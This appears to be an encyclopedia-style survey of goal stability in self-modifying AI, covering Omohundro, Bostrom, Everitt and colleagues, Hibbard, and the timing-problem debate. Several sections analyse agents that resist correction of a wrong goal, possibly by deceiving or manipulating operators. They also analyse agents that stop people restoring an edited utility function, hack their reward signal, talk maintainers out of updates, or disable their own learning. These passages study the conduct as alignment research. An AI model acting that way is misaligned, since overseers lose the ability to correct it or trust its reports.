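# Goal stability and goal-setting in self-modifying AI systems with limited knowledge

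## Background: goals, self-modification and what a system may not know

A self-modifying system is a program, or a machine controlled by one, that can change its own workings or build its replacement. Many such changes leave the system's goal intact. For example, a chess program that rewrites its search routine to run twice as fast still plays to win. But the goal is also part of the program, so a rewrite can change it, by design or by accident. Goal stability is the system's tendency to keep pursuing the same goal after each change. The subject belongs mostly to decision theory, which studies how an agent should choose under uncertainty, and to logic, since a program that reasons about its own code is subject to the limits on proof that Kurt Gödel found in 1931.

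The literature addresses five questions. Would a system that could change its goal keep it? Could it keep the goal if it knows only part of what matters? Can it choose its own goal, or does it only work out the goals its designers gave it? What should it do now if it is unsure what it will value later? And should anybody build such a system?

In *Gödel Machines* (25 September 2003), the computer scientist Jürgen Schmidhuber described a program that rewrites any part of its own code once it has proved the rewrite useful. In a lecture on 3 March 2008, transcribed as *AGI-08 Talk* (2009), Steve Omohundro argued that nearly every sufficiently powerful AI system would protect its goal. Luke Muehlhauser and Pei Wang debated the matter from 7 to 20 April 2012 in *Muehlhauser-Wang Dialogue* (Muehlhauser and Wang, 2012). Muehlhauser then headed the Singularity Institute, a non-profit that studied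 AI safety. Wang, an AI researcher at Temple University, holds that an intelligent system's goals change with its experience.

### Utility, belief and policy

In most of the formal work, an agent takes an action at each step and receives an observation from the environment. The actions and observations so far make up the history. *Self-Modification of Policy and Utility Function in Rational Agents* (Everitt, Filan and colleagues, 2016) gives the agent a belief, which assigns a probability to each possible next observation; a utility function, which scores each history between 0 and 1; and a policy, which picks the next action based on the history.

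A delivery drone illustrates why a system's goals have to be distinguished from its beliefs. Levine (2026), in *Math for AI Safety*, points out that the same drone can carry a pizza or a bomb, depending on its goal. If the goal stays the same but the drone has a false belief, because its map marks a highway as the customer's address, it sets the pizza down in traffic.

The agent chooses the action with the highest expected utility, which it calculates by multiplying the utility of each possible outcome by its probability and adding the results. Each step of delay multiplies the value of a future outcome by a discount factor between 0 and 1. Suppose the drone's utility function gives 1 for a delivered pizza and 0 for anything else. A route over a windy ridge delivers at once with probability 0.70, while a valley route takes two steps longer and works with probability 0.95. With a discount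 factor of 0.9, the valley route is worth 0.95 × 0.9 × 0.9, or about 0.77, so the drone takes it. With a factor of 0.8, the valley route is worth only about 0.61, so the drone takes the ridge. The drone also takes the ridge if the factor stays at 0.9 but it comes to believe that the wind has eased and the ridge route now works with probability 0.8.

Somebody who saw only the change of route could not tell which of these had happened, or whether the drone now had a different goal. As Levine notes, a system's behaviour alone is consistent with many pairings of a belief with a goal. Without further assumptions, no amount of observation will show which pairing is right. Anyone who claims that a real system has kept or lost its goal has to resolve this ambiguity.

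Over a long run, the agent's total utility is u₁ + γu₂ + γ²u₃ and so on, where γ is the discount factor and each u is the utility at one step. This total cannot exceed 1/(1 − γ), which is 10 when γ is 0.9, so the agent can compare even endless futures. In *Performance of Bounded-Rational Agents With the Ability to Self-Modify*, Tětek, Sklenka and Gavenčiak (2020) give another reason to use a constant factor, which is that no other discounting rule that stays the same over time keeps preferences consistent. Under a different rule, an agent may plan today to wait for the larger of two rewards and then, when the day comes, take the smaller. Its goal will seem to have changed, although the only change is that the rewards are closer.

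One reason to suppose that agents maximise expected utility is a theorem proved by John von Neumann and Oskar Morgenstern. It shows that an agent behaves as if it maximises the expected value of some utility function, provided its preferences among gambles meet four conditions: it can compare any two gambles; its preferences never form a circle; they do not flip abruptly when the odds shift slightly; and mixing the same third gamble into both options, in the same proportion, does not change which one it prefers. The usual defence of these conditions is that an agent loses something by breaking them. Omohundro gives the example of a traveller who prefers Memphis to New York, New York to Chicago, and Chicago to Memphis, and so keeps driving in a circle, burning fuel without ending up better off by his own standards.

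The defence is weaker than it looks. Discussing a related argument about incoherent probabilities, Bostrom (2012) observes in *The Superintelligent Will* that an agent which expects to meet no clever bookmaker loses little by being incoherent and saves the effort of fixing it. Levine also concedes that exact maximisation would take unlimited computing power. And trained systems often pursue something other than the reward developers used to train them. The utility function is therefore best read as an idealisation. For systems without one, Armstrong's *General Purpose Intelligence* offers a looser test, which counts an agent as having a goal if it reaches similar outcomes from very different starting points. For example, if an agent ends up making ice cream whatever the circumstances, making ice cream is one of its goals.

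### Final and instrumental goals

An agent pursues a final goal for its own sake and an instrumental goal because it helps to achieve something else. Bostrom gives the example of filing a tax return, which people do to avoid trouble that would get in the way of most other things they care about. Some instrumental goals, such as staying in operation or gathering resources, serve almost any final goal, so Bostrom expects to find them in agents that otherwise have little in common.

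Claims about goal stability concern final goals. An agent needs to revise its instrumental goals to perform well; a chess program that kept attacking a knight after it had left the board would lose. Part of the 2012 disagreement between Muehlhauser and Wang comes from this distinction. Muehlhauser granted that instrumental goals adapt to experience but held that final goals do not change. Wang was discussing the goals a system actively pursues, whatever their origin, including derived goals, which a system produces from earlier goals and its beliefs. Changes in derived goals do not show whether a final goal has changed.

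### How a system can change itself

The simplest way for a system to modify itself is to edit its own code, as Schmidhuber's machine does. Everitt and colleagues also include physical cases, such as a humanoid robot that plugs itself into a terminal to patch its software and a Mars rover that runs into a rock and damages its computer. They count the rover because the accident changes its future policy, so self-modification in their sense can be unintentional.

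A language model is a network trained to predict text. Its behaviour depends on numbers set by training and very little on code that anyone could edit by hand, so it is changed by retraining. Levine lists the stages that now follow the first round of training on text: one teaches the model to follow instructions, another (character training) shapes its personality and values, and another improves its mathematics and programming. People run these stages, and the system modifies itself only when it helps decide what goes into them, for example by picking the examples or writing the scoring rule for its own next round.

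A system can also build a successor. Omohundro thinks designers who forbid a system to change its own code will fail, because the system could build proxy agents to run the changed computations, or write a second program that runs on top of the first and edit that one freely. Whether the resulting agent is the old one rewritten or a new one makes little difference to the question of goals, which is about what that agent pursues.

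The least direct way a system could modify itself is by influencing people. Tětek and colleagues include influence over the human operator, and over the development of a future AI, in their list of possible means. For example, an assistant that talks its maintainer out of an update has influenced a person, but it has also determined what its own code will be next month. They concede that nobody has a clear boundary between an agent changing the world and changing itself when the agent is part of that world.

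Formal models stipulate where the boundary lies. In Everitt and colleagues' model, each action consists of something the agent does in the world and the policy (or utility function) it will use at the next step. The agent can switch at any time to any policy that has a name in the model. This deliberately overstates what real systems can do, because if an agent with this much freedom does no harm with it, one less able to modify itself has fewer chances to.

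Under their definitions, ordinary learning does not count as self-modification. A policy covers every possible history, so a program that acts differently after new experience is still following the policy it started with. The definitions also blur the distinction between a change of behaviour and a change of goal. Any policy is optimal for a utility function that gives 1 when the latest action is the one the policy prescribes and 0 otherwise. One can therefore always describe a change in an agent's behaviour as a change in its goal, though the description will often be uninformative.

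### Four kinds of limited knowledge

A driver with an old map can have a sound goal and reason well, yet still turn into a closed street because she doesn't know it is closed. Wang stresses that this kind of ignorance alone rules out any guarantee of safety, because a system whose goals everyone approves of can still do damage in a situation it has not met before.

The worry particular to self-modification is that a system may know a good deal about the world but not what its changes to itself will do. Omohundro describes a system that subtly changes its goal while improving itself, and would then act badly, by the standard of its original goal, for the rest of its future. Everitt and colleagues exclude this case by assuming that the agent knows what each self-modification will do, and they name this assumption as the next one to relax. It is a strong assumption for a trained network, since,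 according to Levine, the engineers who design such networks often cannot follow how they work.

An agent may also not know what its own reasoning will conclude, just as a shopper who can see the price of every item in her basket does not know the total until she adds them up. Everitt, Lea and Hutter (2018) explain in *AGI Safety Literature Review* that standard probability theory assumes agents know all the logical consequences of their beliefs. The fiftieth digit of pi is such a consequence, so the theory gives no advice on how to bet on it before calculating it. Levine describes a solution called logical induction, which sets a price on each unproved statement as if it were a stock and revises the prices as proofs come in. The prices must be set so that no trader with bounded risk and reasonable computing time can make unlimited profit. The gap in standard theory matters for successors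 because an agent that tries to predict what a cleverer version of itself will decide must predict conclusions it has not yet reached.

The last kind is ignorance of one's own goal. Bostrom gives the example of a person who decides to have a child and may predict that she will come to value the child for its own sake, although she does not much like children now. He also thinks that people often do not know precisely what their final goals are, and he rightly treats this as a separate situation. Finding out what one already valued is a change of belief, whereas coming to value something new is a change of goal. An agent with reason to welcome the discovery may have reason to prevent the change of goal.

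Arguments about goal stability involve different kinds of ignorance, which writers often confuse because one word covers them all. We can infer little about one kind of limitation from a result about another. Wang defines intelligence as the ability to adapt under "insufficient knowledge and resources", which covers both missing facts and missing computing time. Muehlhauser replied that a system with plenty of knowledge and resources, and whose final goal we know, will predictably work towards that goal. Both can be right because they are describing different systems. Tětek and colleagues use "knowledge" to mean the agent's utility function, belief and discount factor. In their model, errors in these are comparatively mild, because self-modification does not increase the worst loss they can cause. But an agent that occasionally fails to pick its best action can do exponentially worse over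 time.

### Intelligence and goals

The orthogonality thesis, named by Bostrom, is the claim that almost any level of intelligence can in principle be combined with almost any final goal. Intelligence here means skill at prediction, planning and means-ends reasoning, so a highly intelligent system could have counting the grains of sand on one beach as its only final goal.

The orthogonality thesis is a claim about which agents are possible. Bostrom does not say that it would be easy to give a system whatever goal one liked. Armstrong defends the thesis but thinks it false if taken literally, so he excludes goals that refer to the agent's own intelligence, such as the wish to be much less efficient, and goals so complicated that the agent could not function, such as one that takes five planets' worth of material to write down. He also does not argue that a single agent's goals and intelligence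 can vary freely over time, which would be hard even to define. An intelligent system might therefore start with almost any goal, but whether it would keep that goal after rewriting itself is a separate question. Bostrom allows, for example, that an intelligent mind that can modify itself and urgently wants to be stupid may not stay intelligent for very long.

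## Why an agent would keep its present goal

When an agent considers changing its goal, it can judge the change only by its present goal. Suppose a chess program could turn itself into a checkers program. It predicts that its successor would win no games of chess, so it rejects the change, however good the successor would be at checkers. The program only has to predict what its successor would do and rank possible futures by its present goal, which it can do without being fond of chess.

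### The argument from self-improvement

Omohundro reaches this conclusion by asking what a system would do if it could improve itself. He assumes only that the system, whether built from neural networks, theorem provers or something else, picks the actions most likely to achieve its goal. A faster algorithm would help at every later step, so the system has a strong reason to look for one. It also has a reason to study its own workings before altering them, because a botched change to its goal would damage everything it does afterward.

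A system's programmers may have left its goal implicit in a complicated algorithm. But the system can foresee that its later versions will also modify themselves, and they can serve the present goal only if they can tell what it is. Omohundro concludes that the system will write its goal out. He expects it to use a utility function, because other kinds of preference leave an agent open to exploitation. Competitors and natural selection remove only the inconsistencies that somebody is exploiting now. A system that can inspect itself can look for all of them, including those nobody has found yet, and fix any that don't take too many resources to fix.

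Once a system's goal is stored in one place, a single edit can reverse everything the system does. Omohundro imagines an agent that loves books and then, through a random mutation or at the suggestion of an arsonist, acquires the goal of burning them. The agent would then destroy the books it had wanted to protect, so he expects a system to guard its utility function with great care.

The prediction that systems will end up with utility functions is the most doubtful part of this argument, since incoherence often does an agent little harm. But the conclusion doesn't depend on that prediction. An agent with vague and slightly inconsistent preferences about books can still see that a book-burning successor would be bad for books. It will have more trouble judging small changes, because a vague goal doesn't clearly determine whether they are good or bad.

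Omohundro (2007), in *The Basic AI Drives*, calls goal preservation and similar tendencies "drives", meaning that they will be present unless somebody explicitly counteracts them. Bostrom avoids the word because it suggests an inner tug that willpower might resist. He argues that an agent is more likely to work for its present final goals in the future if it still has them then, so it has an instrumental reason now to prevent changes to them.

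Bostrom considers this reason more basic than the reason to survive. Most people would put survival first because it is usually one of their final goals. A software agent can copy itself exactly, move to another machine or swap its memories, so it may have little reason to protect any particular body. For example, if a program's goal is to calculate digits of pi, destroying its server does not set back that goal as long as a copy carries on elsewhere, but the work stops if the copy adopts a different goal.

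In *Formalizing Convergent Instrumental Goals*, Benson-Tilsen and Soares (2016) answer the objection that nobody can predict what a very intelligent system will do. A weak chess player can predict that a strong program will win without being able to predict its next move. Similarly, we can expect a system whose goal is to make paperclips to protect that goal, even if we do not know how, because it predicts that changing the goal would lead to fewer paperclips. Their theorems do not directly support this claim, because they are about gathering resources. They show that an agent will exploit a region of the universe it does not care about if the resources from that region let it do better elsewhere.

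### When an agent would change its goal

Both Omohundro and Bostrom allow exceptions, including some goals that refer to themselves. Omohundro describes an agent whose utility is the total future time during which its stored utility function equals zero. This agent does best by overwriting that function with zero. He calls the case obscure and doubts that anyone would want to build such a system. But Bostrom gives a more ordinary example, an agent whose final goal is to become motivated by compassion. Plenty of people wish they were kinder, so the exception isn't limited to obscure cases.

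Another exception arises because a detailed utility function takes up memory and processing time, and parts of it may never matter. A delivery drone that works only in the Netherlands might delete the part of its goal that covers avalanches. Bostrom says an agent has a reason to do this when keeping that part uses a lot of resources relative to the chance that it will ever make a difference. Omohundro thinks this situation is unlikely to arise.

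The most widely applicable exception involves other agents. Suppose a thief can take cargo worth 5 to an agent, and the agent would lose another 2 by hunting the thief down and recover nothing. An agent that cares only about cargo will not give chase. A thief who can read its utility function knows this, and steals. Now suppose the agent adds a term to its utility function that makes revenge worth more than 2 to it, and shows the thief the new version. The thief stays away and the agent keeps its cargo, so changing its goal served the old goal better than keeping it would have. Omohundro credits this case to Carl Shulman.

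Bostrom extends the point from threats to bargains. An agent may lose good deals if its partners cannot trust it to keep its side, so it might make honouring its commitments a final goal and let them verify the change. Others may also want the agent to have a certain goal, which can give it a reason to oblige or frustrate them. All this depends on how well one agent can check another's goals. People can only infer each other's goals, but programs that can read each other's code might check them much better, so they could change goals for strategic reasons more often than people do.

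Bostrom adds a case involving agents that follow evidential decision theory, under which an agent considers what its choice is evidence for as well as what it causes. Such an agent may believe that similar agents exist elsewhere in the universe and tend to choose as it does. It might then adopt a goal that includes their welfare, because doing so would be evidence that they have adopted a goal that includes its welfare. But he points out that the agent could get the same result by keeping its goal and always acting as if it had the altruistic one.

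In each of these cases, the agent changes its goal because its present goal recommends the change. The exceptions are therefore consistent with the premise that an agent judges a change by its present goal, but they show that this premise does not always lead to goal preservation.

People often let their values drift without much concern, which makes them an awkward test of the argument. Bostrom suggests that this is often because they do not know precisely what their final goals are. When someone knowingly accepts a change in values, he explains it by a goal the person already had. In his example, a person who decides to have a child may already have wanted to become someone who cares about another person for that person's own sake. Or she may have wanted the experiences and social role of a parent, and the change in her values came with them. These explanations are plausible, but almost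 any change can be explained by assuming hidden final goals, so human behaviour is weak evidence on either side.

Later writers have treated the two accounts as one theory. *Challenges to the Omohundro–Bostrom framework for AI motivations* (Häggström, 2018) examines the combined theory for weaknesses in four ways. The theory's core can also be stated mathematically, which makes it easier to see what it depends on.

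### Three ways to value a self-modification

In Everitt and colleagues' model, every action also sets the agent's policy or utility function for the next step. An agent that picks a new utility function will then follow whatever policy is best according to that function. Keeping the current policy or function is also a choice, and an agent that keeps it must make that choice again at every step.

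An agent that picks its best action must calculate how good each action is, and this calculation can go wrong in two places. The agent scores future events with a utility function, which could be the one it has now or the one it will have by then. It also forecasts its own later actions, and the forecast may or may not account for the changes it makes to itself. Everitt and colleagues define three agents that differ in these two choices. In the table, uₜ is the utility function at step t, hₜ is the history through step t (excluding any record of self-modifications), and γ is the discount factor.

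| Agent | Value of an action at step t |
|---|---|
| Hedonistic | E_ig[uₜ₊₁(hₜ) + γuₜ₊₂(hₜ₊₁) + γ²uₜ₊₃(hₜ₊₂) + …] |
| Ignorant | E_ig[uₜ(hₜ) + γuₜ(hₜ₊₁) + γ²uₜ(hₜ₊₂) + …] |
| Realistic | E_re[uₜ(hₜ) + γuₜ(hₜ₊₁) + γ²uₜ(hₜ₊₂) + …] |

E is the expected value according to the agent's beliefs. In E_ig, the agent assumes that the policy it is now evaluating will pick all its later actions, whatever edits it makes. In E_re, the agent assumes that each later action will come from the policy it will have at that point.

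A novelist is offered a pill that would make her content to stare at a wall for the rest of her life. If she reasons like the hedonistic agent, she takes it, because she will be delighted with her life afterwards. If she reasons like the ignorant agent, she sees no harm in it, because she assumes she will go on writing as before. If she reasons like the realistic agent, she refuses, because she wants to write novels and can see that she won't after taking it.

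### The chess player's edit

Everitt and colleagues illustrate the difference with a chess-playing agent that types its moves into a text interface. After each move it receives a description of the board and a reward between 0 and 1, which depends on whether the move was legal and whether either side has just won. Its utility function is the reward. The designers expect it to look for good chess moves. But the interface has a bug, and the agent discovers that typing a certain command replaces its utility function with one that always returns 1.

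The original example has no numbers, so suppose that honest play earns 0.6 a step on average and that the discount factor is 0.9. Honest play is then worth 0.6/(1 − 0.9), or 6. After the edit, every move looks perfect to the agent, so it has no reason to play well. Suppose its play then earns 0.1 a step by the pre-edit standard, which is worth 0.1/(1 − 0.9), or 1. The edit takes effect one step after the agent chooses it, so the agent can still make one good move first. By the pre-edit standard, the whole plan is worth 0.6 + 0.9 × 1, or 1.5.

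| Agent | Value of honest play | Value of the edit | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hedonistic | 6 | 10 | Makes the edit |
| Ignorant | 6 | 6 | May do either |
| Realistic | 6 | 1.5 | Keeps its goal |

The hedonistic agent values the edit at 10, the maximum, because it scores every step with the new function, which always returns 1. Everitt and colleagues prove the general case as Theorem 14. Let π′ be the policy that always switches to the utility function that returns 1. Then for any other policy π and any history h,

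V_he(π, h) ≤ V_he(π′, h) = 1/(1 − γ),

where V_he is the hedonistic value of following a policy from that history on. Better foresight would not help. The same result holds for a hedonistic agent that correctly predicts how its edits will change its behaviour, because the fault is in scoring the future by a function the agent is free to choose.

The agent's behavior after the edit is less clear. In the worst case, it cares only about surviving to keep getting perfect scores, and tries to stop anyone from restoring the old function. Everitt and colleagues compare such an agent to a computer virus, which can be hard to get rid of even though it is very simple. Alternatively, the agent might be indifferent to being switched off. They do not work out which conditions lead to which outcome.

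Theorem 15 covers the ignorant agent. Take two policies, π and π̃, that are identical except that after some history h they make different self-modifications while doing the same thing in the world. Then

V_ig(π̃, h) = V_ig(π, h).

The agent's forecast leaves out the effects of its edits to itself, so no edit can look better or worse than another. The agent is therefore indifferent to changing itself and might damage its own circuits. Designers can easily build such an agent by accident, since in a standard agent model, actions affect only the outside world.

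Theorem 16 says that a realistic agent is safe from both failures. Suppose its first policy, π₁, is the best one by the realistic formula with its first utility function, u₁. Then at every later step t, after any sequence of observations,

Q_re(h, πₜ(h)) = Q_re(h, π₁(h)),

where Q_re is the realistic value of an action by u₁, h is the history so far and πₜ is the policy the agent has by then. In other words, whatever the agent has turned itself into, its next action is as good by the original goal as the one its original policy would have picked.

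The proof goes one step at a time. Suppose the agent has acted optimally by u₁ so far and is choosing its next policy. If a candidate policy would do worse than π₁ after some possible observation, its expected value is strictly lower than that of π₁, because it does no better after any other observation and the agent's beliefs give every observation some chance of occurring. The agent therefore does not choose it. The policy it does choose is also optimal by u₁, and the same reasoning applies at the next step.

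The guarantee covers only situations that the agent's own choices lead to, so a later policy may prescribe terrible moves for situations the agent never allows to arise. Under the theorem, the agent can also rewrite itself in ways that don't affect how well it does by u₁. It can adopt faster code, or even replace u₁ with a different function that leads to choices equally good by u₁.

### The earlier proof and its tie-breaking rule

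Hibbard (2011), in *Model-based Utility Functions*, had already proved a weaker result. His agent also picks an action and its next policy together, and it values the future as the realistic agent does. Proposition 4 states that under the best policy, π*, the agent always has an available choice of the form (a, π*), in which it takes some action a and keeps its policy. Hibbard assumes a constant discount factor, an environment that can neither read nor alter the agent's program, and an agent that changes its policy only for a strict improvement. He defends the last assumption by asking why an agent would bother to modify itself for no gain.

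That assumption matters more than it seems to, because Hibbard's statement is also true of ignorant agents, as Everitt and colleagues point out. An ignorant agent sees no difference between editing itself and leaving itself alone, so a rule that settles ties in favour of no change will keep it as it is. Without the rule, it may do anything. Hibbard therefore shows only that there is an optimal policy that leaves itself unmodified. Theorem 16 is stronger and more useful to a designer concerned with safety, because it shows that every optimal policy makes only harmless modifications, however the agent breaks ties.

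Hibbard also explains why his result does not stop an agent from improving its beliefs. An agent predicts with its present beliefs, so it cannot foresee that different beliefs would predict the world better. It has to learn this from what has already happened. But it can judge a change of goal in advance by the consequences. The agent in these models therefore revises its beliefs from experience and keeps its goal.

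### What the theorem assumes

Everitt and colleagues concede that the good performance of realistic agents is "nearly tautological", because they measure performance by how much utility an agent can really expect under its first utility function, and they define the realistic agent as one that maximises this quantity. The theorems are informative mainly because of the other two agents, which show that either scoring the future by the wrong utility function or failing to predict the effects of an edit is enough to ruin an agent's performance.

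This weakens the claim that almost every sufficiently powerful system will protect its goal. High intelligence does not turn the hedonistic agent into a realistic one, and may only help it find the bug in the interface sooner. Everitt and colleagues warn that this danger is greatest for agents built to maximise reward at each moment, as in reinforcement learning, where a system learns from a numerical reward for its actions. The claim therefore also needs the premise that the system values the future by its present goal, and whether rationality requires this is disputed.

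The model also assumes that neither the agent's utility nor its observations depend on its self-modifications as such. Everitt and colleagues call this mainly a technical assumption. It means designers do not need to write a penalty for self-modification into the utility function, which would be hard to do without also forbidding useful changes such as faster code. But the assumption also rules out most of the exceptions that Omohundro and Bostrom allow. An agent that wants to become compassionate has a utility function that refers to its own goal. When the thief reads the agent's utility function and stays away, the agent's observations depend on its edits to that function. So the theorem does not show that an agent would keep its goal in a world where others can see it.

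Theorem 16 also requires that the agent's first policy be exactly optimal and that the agent know what each edit will do. No real system meets the first condition. Benson-Tilsen and Soares acknowledge that their own model has the same limitation, since exact maximisation would require something close to omniscience. They argue that such a model still indicates what a powerful but imperfect system would do if it could work out how. This is reasonable for a goal like gathering resources, where a clumsy attempt usually still gets the agent something. The argument is less convincing for goal preservation, because one mistaken edit can change the goal that guides every later decision.

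The theorem also does not cover an agent that keeps its goal but tampers with the evidence. Everitt and colleagues note that their chess player might keep its utility function and hack the chess program so that it reports a high reward for every move. Omohundro gives a similar example of a chess robot whose goal is to maximize an internal counter of games won. The robot can stop playing and increase the counter directly. He recommends defining the goal by what should happen in the world.

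Hibbard's agent first learns a model of its environment and then computes utility from the state of the model, rather than directly from its raw observations. In one of his examples, the agent must predict a switch that it can observe directly and that takes a new random value every four steps. By watching the switch, the agent can be right on three steps out of four and half the time on the remaining one, for an average utility of 0.875. It can also replace its observations with a signal of its choosing, but it would then lose track of the switch and its average utility would fall to 0.5, so it leaves its observations alone. Hibbard gives examples of this behavior but no general proof. He also warns that no mathematical argument can guarantee how a physical agent will behave, since it may make mistakes or fail to stop others from corrupting it.

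### Keeping a goal that is wrong

The theorem measures success by the agent's first utility function, even if the designers wrote the wrong one. Suppose they meant to reward winning at chess but mistakenly rewarded capturing pieces. A realistic agent will see that correcting the mistake would lead to fewer captures, and it will resist, as Everitt and colleagues acknowledge. Benson-Tilsen and Soares add that it may have a reason to deceive or manipulate its operators to keep its goal. Because such an agent protects a bad goal as well as a good one, others have looked for designs that accept correction.

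The same reasoning can lead an agent to switch off its own learning. Designers might start a household robot with a rough guess at what its owner wants and have it replace its utility function as it learns more. If its first function assigns high utility to making coffee, further learning may leave it with one that assigns high utility to making tea, which would be a loss by the first function. Everitt and colleagues conclude that such an agent will want to turn itself into one that no longer learns.

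They see a related problem with exploration. An agent that always does what looks best may never discover that its beliefs about the world are wrong, so designers sometimes make it act at random. A chess-playing agent, for example, might have to make one random move in every twenty. Most of these moves are mistakes according to the agent's present beliefs, so it has a reason to delete the rule, even though the random moves might have led it to a better way to play.

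## Whether rationality requires an agent to keep its goal

The realistic agent of Everitt and colleagues keeps its goal because it is defined to evaluate the whole future by its current goal. But Omohundro and Bostrom make claims about very intelligent agents in general, including ones quite unlike any we know, so they need a reason that applies to all of them. One possible reason is that it would be irrational for an agent to give up its goal. Southan, Ward and Semler (2025) argue in *A Timing Problem for Instrumental Convergence* that this would not be irrational.

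### The timing problem

Their argument depends on a distinction between two kinds of rationality. Means-rationality, also called instrumental rationality, is adopting suitable means to one's ends. Almost everyone counts it as part of practical rationality, according to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Instrumental Rationality* (2013). Ends-rationality is choosing the ends themselves for good reasons. Southan and colleagues set ends-rationality aside because people who expect agents to preserve their goals usually also accept the orthogonality thesis, which holds that intelligent agents can have almost any end.

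Suppose a gardener's final goal is that a pear tree should survive two dry summers, and the tree needs watering in both. She waters it through the first summer. In the winter somebody offers her a pill that would remove the goal. She takes it, and the next summer she lets the tree die. The argument that she has done nothing instrumentally irrational goes as follows:

1. Means-rationality requires an agent to take the necessary means to the ends it has.
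2. It requires nothing for the sake of ends the agent does not have.
3. An agent that drops an end no longer has it.
4. So an agent that takes the necessary means until it drops the end never fails to take the means to an end it has.

Suppose a gardener wants a tree to live and waters it one summer. By the next summer she no longer has that goal, and she doesn't water the tree. Critics who call her irrational have to say when she was irrational, and Southan and colleagues think she was not irrational at any point.

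A common way of stating the rule makes their conclusion less strange. Suppose a swimmer intends to race tomorrow and believes she must register online to do so, but does not intend to register. This combination of attitudes is irrational. She can satisfy the rule equally well by registering or by giving up the race.

The gardener may still have made another kind of mistake. If caring for the tree made her life better, she has harmed herself, and if letting it die was wrong, she had a moral reason to refuse the pill. But these reasons do not apply to every possible agent. A machine might have no well-being to lose, and the prediction that intelligent agents will preserve their goals is not supposed to depend on their recognising moral truths.

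### Will, may and must

It is easy to confuse three claims: that a rational agent *will* keep its goal (a prediction), that it *may* keep its goal without being irrational (a permission), and that it *must* keep its goal or else be irrational (a requirement).

The timing problem is an argument against the claim that rationality requires an agent to keep its goal. Southan and colleagues accept that rationality permits an agent to keep its goal. They also concede that doing so is normally sensible, because it usually makes the agent more likely to achieve the goal. They claim only that dropping a goal would not in itself make an agent instrumentally irrational, and they do not predict that agents will drop their goals.

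Southan and colleagues reject the claim that a rational agent will tend to preserve its goals because doing so makes it better at achieving them. But their argument refutes this claim only if the prediction depends on rationality requiring agents to keep their goals, and it need not. Rationality does not require anyone to prefer coffee to tea, yet we can predict fairly reliably what a regular coffee drinker will order. If rationality permits an agent either to keep its goal or to drop it, we need to know something else about the agent to predict which it will do.

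### The decision to drop the goal

The obvious reply is that the gardener was irrational in the winter, when she took the pill, because she still wanted the tree to live and knew that it would die if she stopped wanting this. To keep the tree alive, she needed to keep that desire, just as she needed to keep her watering can.

Southan and colleagues call this reply the delay objection. They agree that an agent normally violates means-rationality if it ensures now that it will later lack the means it needs. The gardener would be irrational to throw away her only watering can. But they make an exception when the means is the goal itself, because the failure then always comes after the agent has stopped having the goal, so the agent never fails at a goal it still has.

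This exception is hard to justify. Means-rationality requires an agent to take the means to its end, and an agent can fail to do so even if it never fails to achieve the end. A gardener who throws away her can is irrational even if it rains all summer and the tree survives. Or suppose a neighbour does the watering, and the gardener could slip him the pill. This would plainly be irrational as long as she wants the tree to live. If she takes the pill herself, the tree dies in the same way, and the only difference is that she will not mind. In the winter she wanted the tree to live, which is different from wanting to avoid failure at whatever she happens to want later.

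Some goals have a better defence, because the timing problem is weakest for deliberate self-modification. A person can drop an intention simply by changing her mind, as the swimmer does when she gives up the race, and then there may be no moment at which she both has the end and decides against it. The gardener, however, has to choose to take a pill while she still has her goal. A program that edits its own goal is more like the gardener, because the old goal guides the program's choices until it has found the relevant code, written the new version and installed it.

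### Agents that look only one step ahead

In terms of utility, whether a machine keeps its goal can depend on how far ahead it looks. Suppose a machine that makes paperclips can press either of two buttons. Each button makes 10 paperclips now, but the second also changes the machine's goal to baking cakes. If the machine counts only the paperclips made in the present step, the buttons have equal utility and it may press either. If it counts the total over five steps and can make 10 in each, it presses the first button, which leads to 50 paperclips, while the second leads to only 10. It would make the same choice if it counted just two steps, since the first button would then lead to 20 paperclips and the second to 10.

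The machine can still change its goal when doing so would not affect the number of paperclips, for example if it has run out of wire and will make no more anyway. Otherwise, dropping the goal looks acceptable only to an agent that ignores the future or, like the hedonistic agent, judges the future by some other goal.

Southan and colleagues would reject this diagnosis because they do not assume any particular utility function. On their view, an agent may foresee that the tree will die and judge this by its present goal, but regard the failure as irrelevant because it will not have the goal by then. One can test this idea with a scoring rule that gives 0 to everything that happens after the agent drops the goal. Suppose the gardener has a 90% chance of saving the tree if she keeps her goal and no chance if she drops it. She can score a living tree 1 and a dead one 0, or a living tree 0 and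 a dead one −1.

| Living tree / dead tree | Does the outcome count after she drops the goal? | Value of keeping | Value of dropping |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 / 0 | Yes | 0.9 | 0 |
| 1 / 0 | No | 0.9 | 0 |
| 0 / −1 | Yes | −0.1 | −1 |
| 0 / −1 | No | −0.1 | 0 |

In ordinary expected-utility theory the two scales are equivalent, and she keeps her goal on both. If outcomes stop counting once she drops the goal, the scales lead to opposite choices. On the scale that counts only failures, she would drop any goal she was not certain to achieve. Southan and colleagues are not committed to this rule, since they say only what rationality permits. But the example shows that their exception does not fit easily into the theory that most of the formal work uses. Someone who holds that rational agents maximise expected utility by their present goal has good reason to reject the exception.

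### What it is to have a goal

Another reply is that an agent that would give up its goal so easily never really had it. If an employee says his goal is to finish a report but does not care whether it gets finished, we would not believe him. On this view, having a goal partly means being disposed to make the choices one expects to achieve it. An agent usually expects that dropping its goal would prevent the goal from being achieved, so the disposition that makes it pursue the goal also makes it protect the goal.

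Southan and colleagues use a broader notion of a goal, which requires only that the agent intend to bring something about for its own sake. They do so because a claim about every superintelligence must also cover any that have ends without being attached to them. Gandhi would presumably refuse to become someone willing to murder, and a committed egoist might refuse to become an altruist, but an alien intelligence might lack this kind of attachment to its ends.

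The choice between these notions is partly verbal. But if protecting a goal is part of having one, then agents with goals will tend to protect them, and we hardly need a theory of rationality to predict this. We would then have to find out whether a given system has goals in this demanding sense. Armstrong's test is looser: an agent passes if it reaches similar outcomes from different starting points. Passing does not show that a system has goals in the demanding sense, because it might pass in every situation where its goal is fixed and still give up the goal the first time it could.

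### An agent with random desires

Defenders and critics both say that keeping a goal promotes it. Nathaniel Sharadin argues in *Promotionalism, Orthogonality, and Instrumental Convergence* that Bostrom's reasoning needs an account of what promoting a goal is. On a probabilistic account, an action promotes a goal by making the agent more likely to achieve it. But something that would promote an agent's goal may still not be worth pursuing. In *Instrumental Divergence*, J. Dmitri Gallow points out that being a billionaire would help him achieve his ends, but he is unlikely to try to become one because it would take time and he might fail. Protecting a goal may likewise not be worthwhile. If an agent has a 1% chance of losing a goal worth 100 to it, the expected loss is 1, so it does better to accept the risk than to give up 3 to protect the goal.

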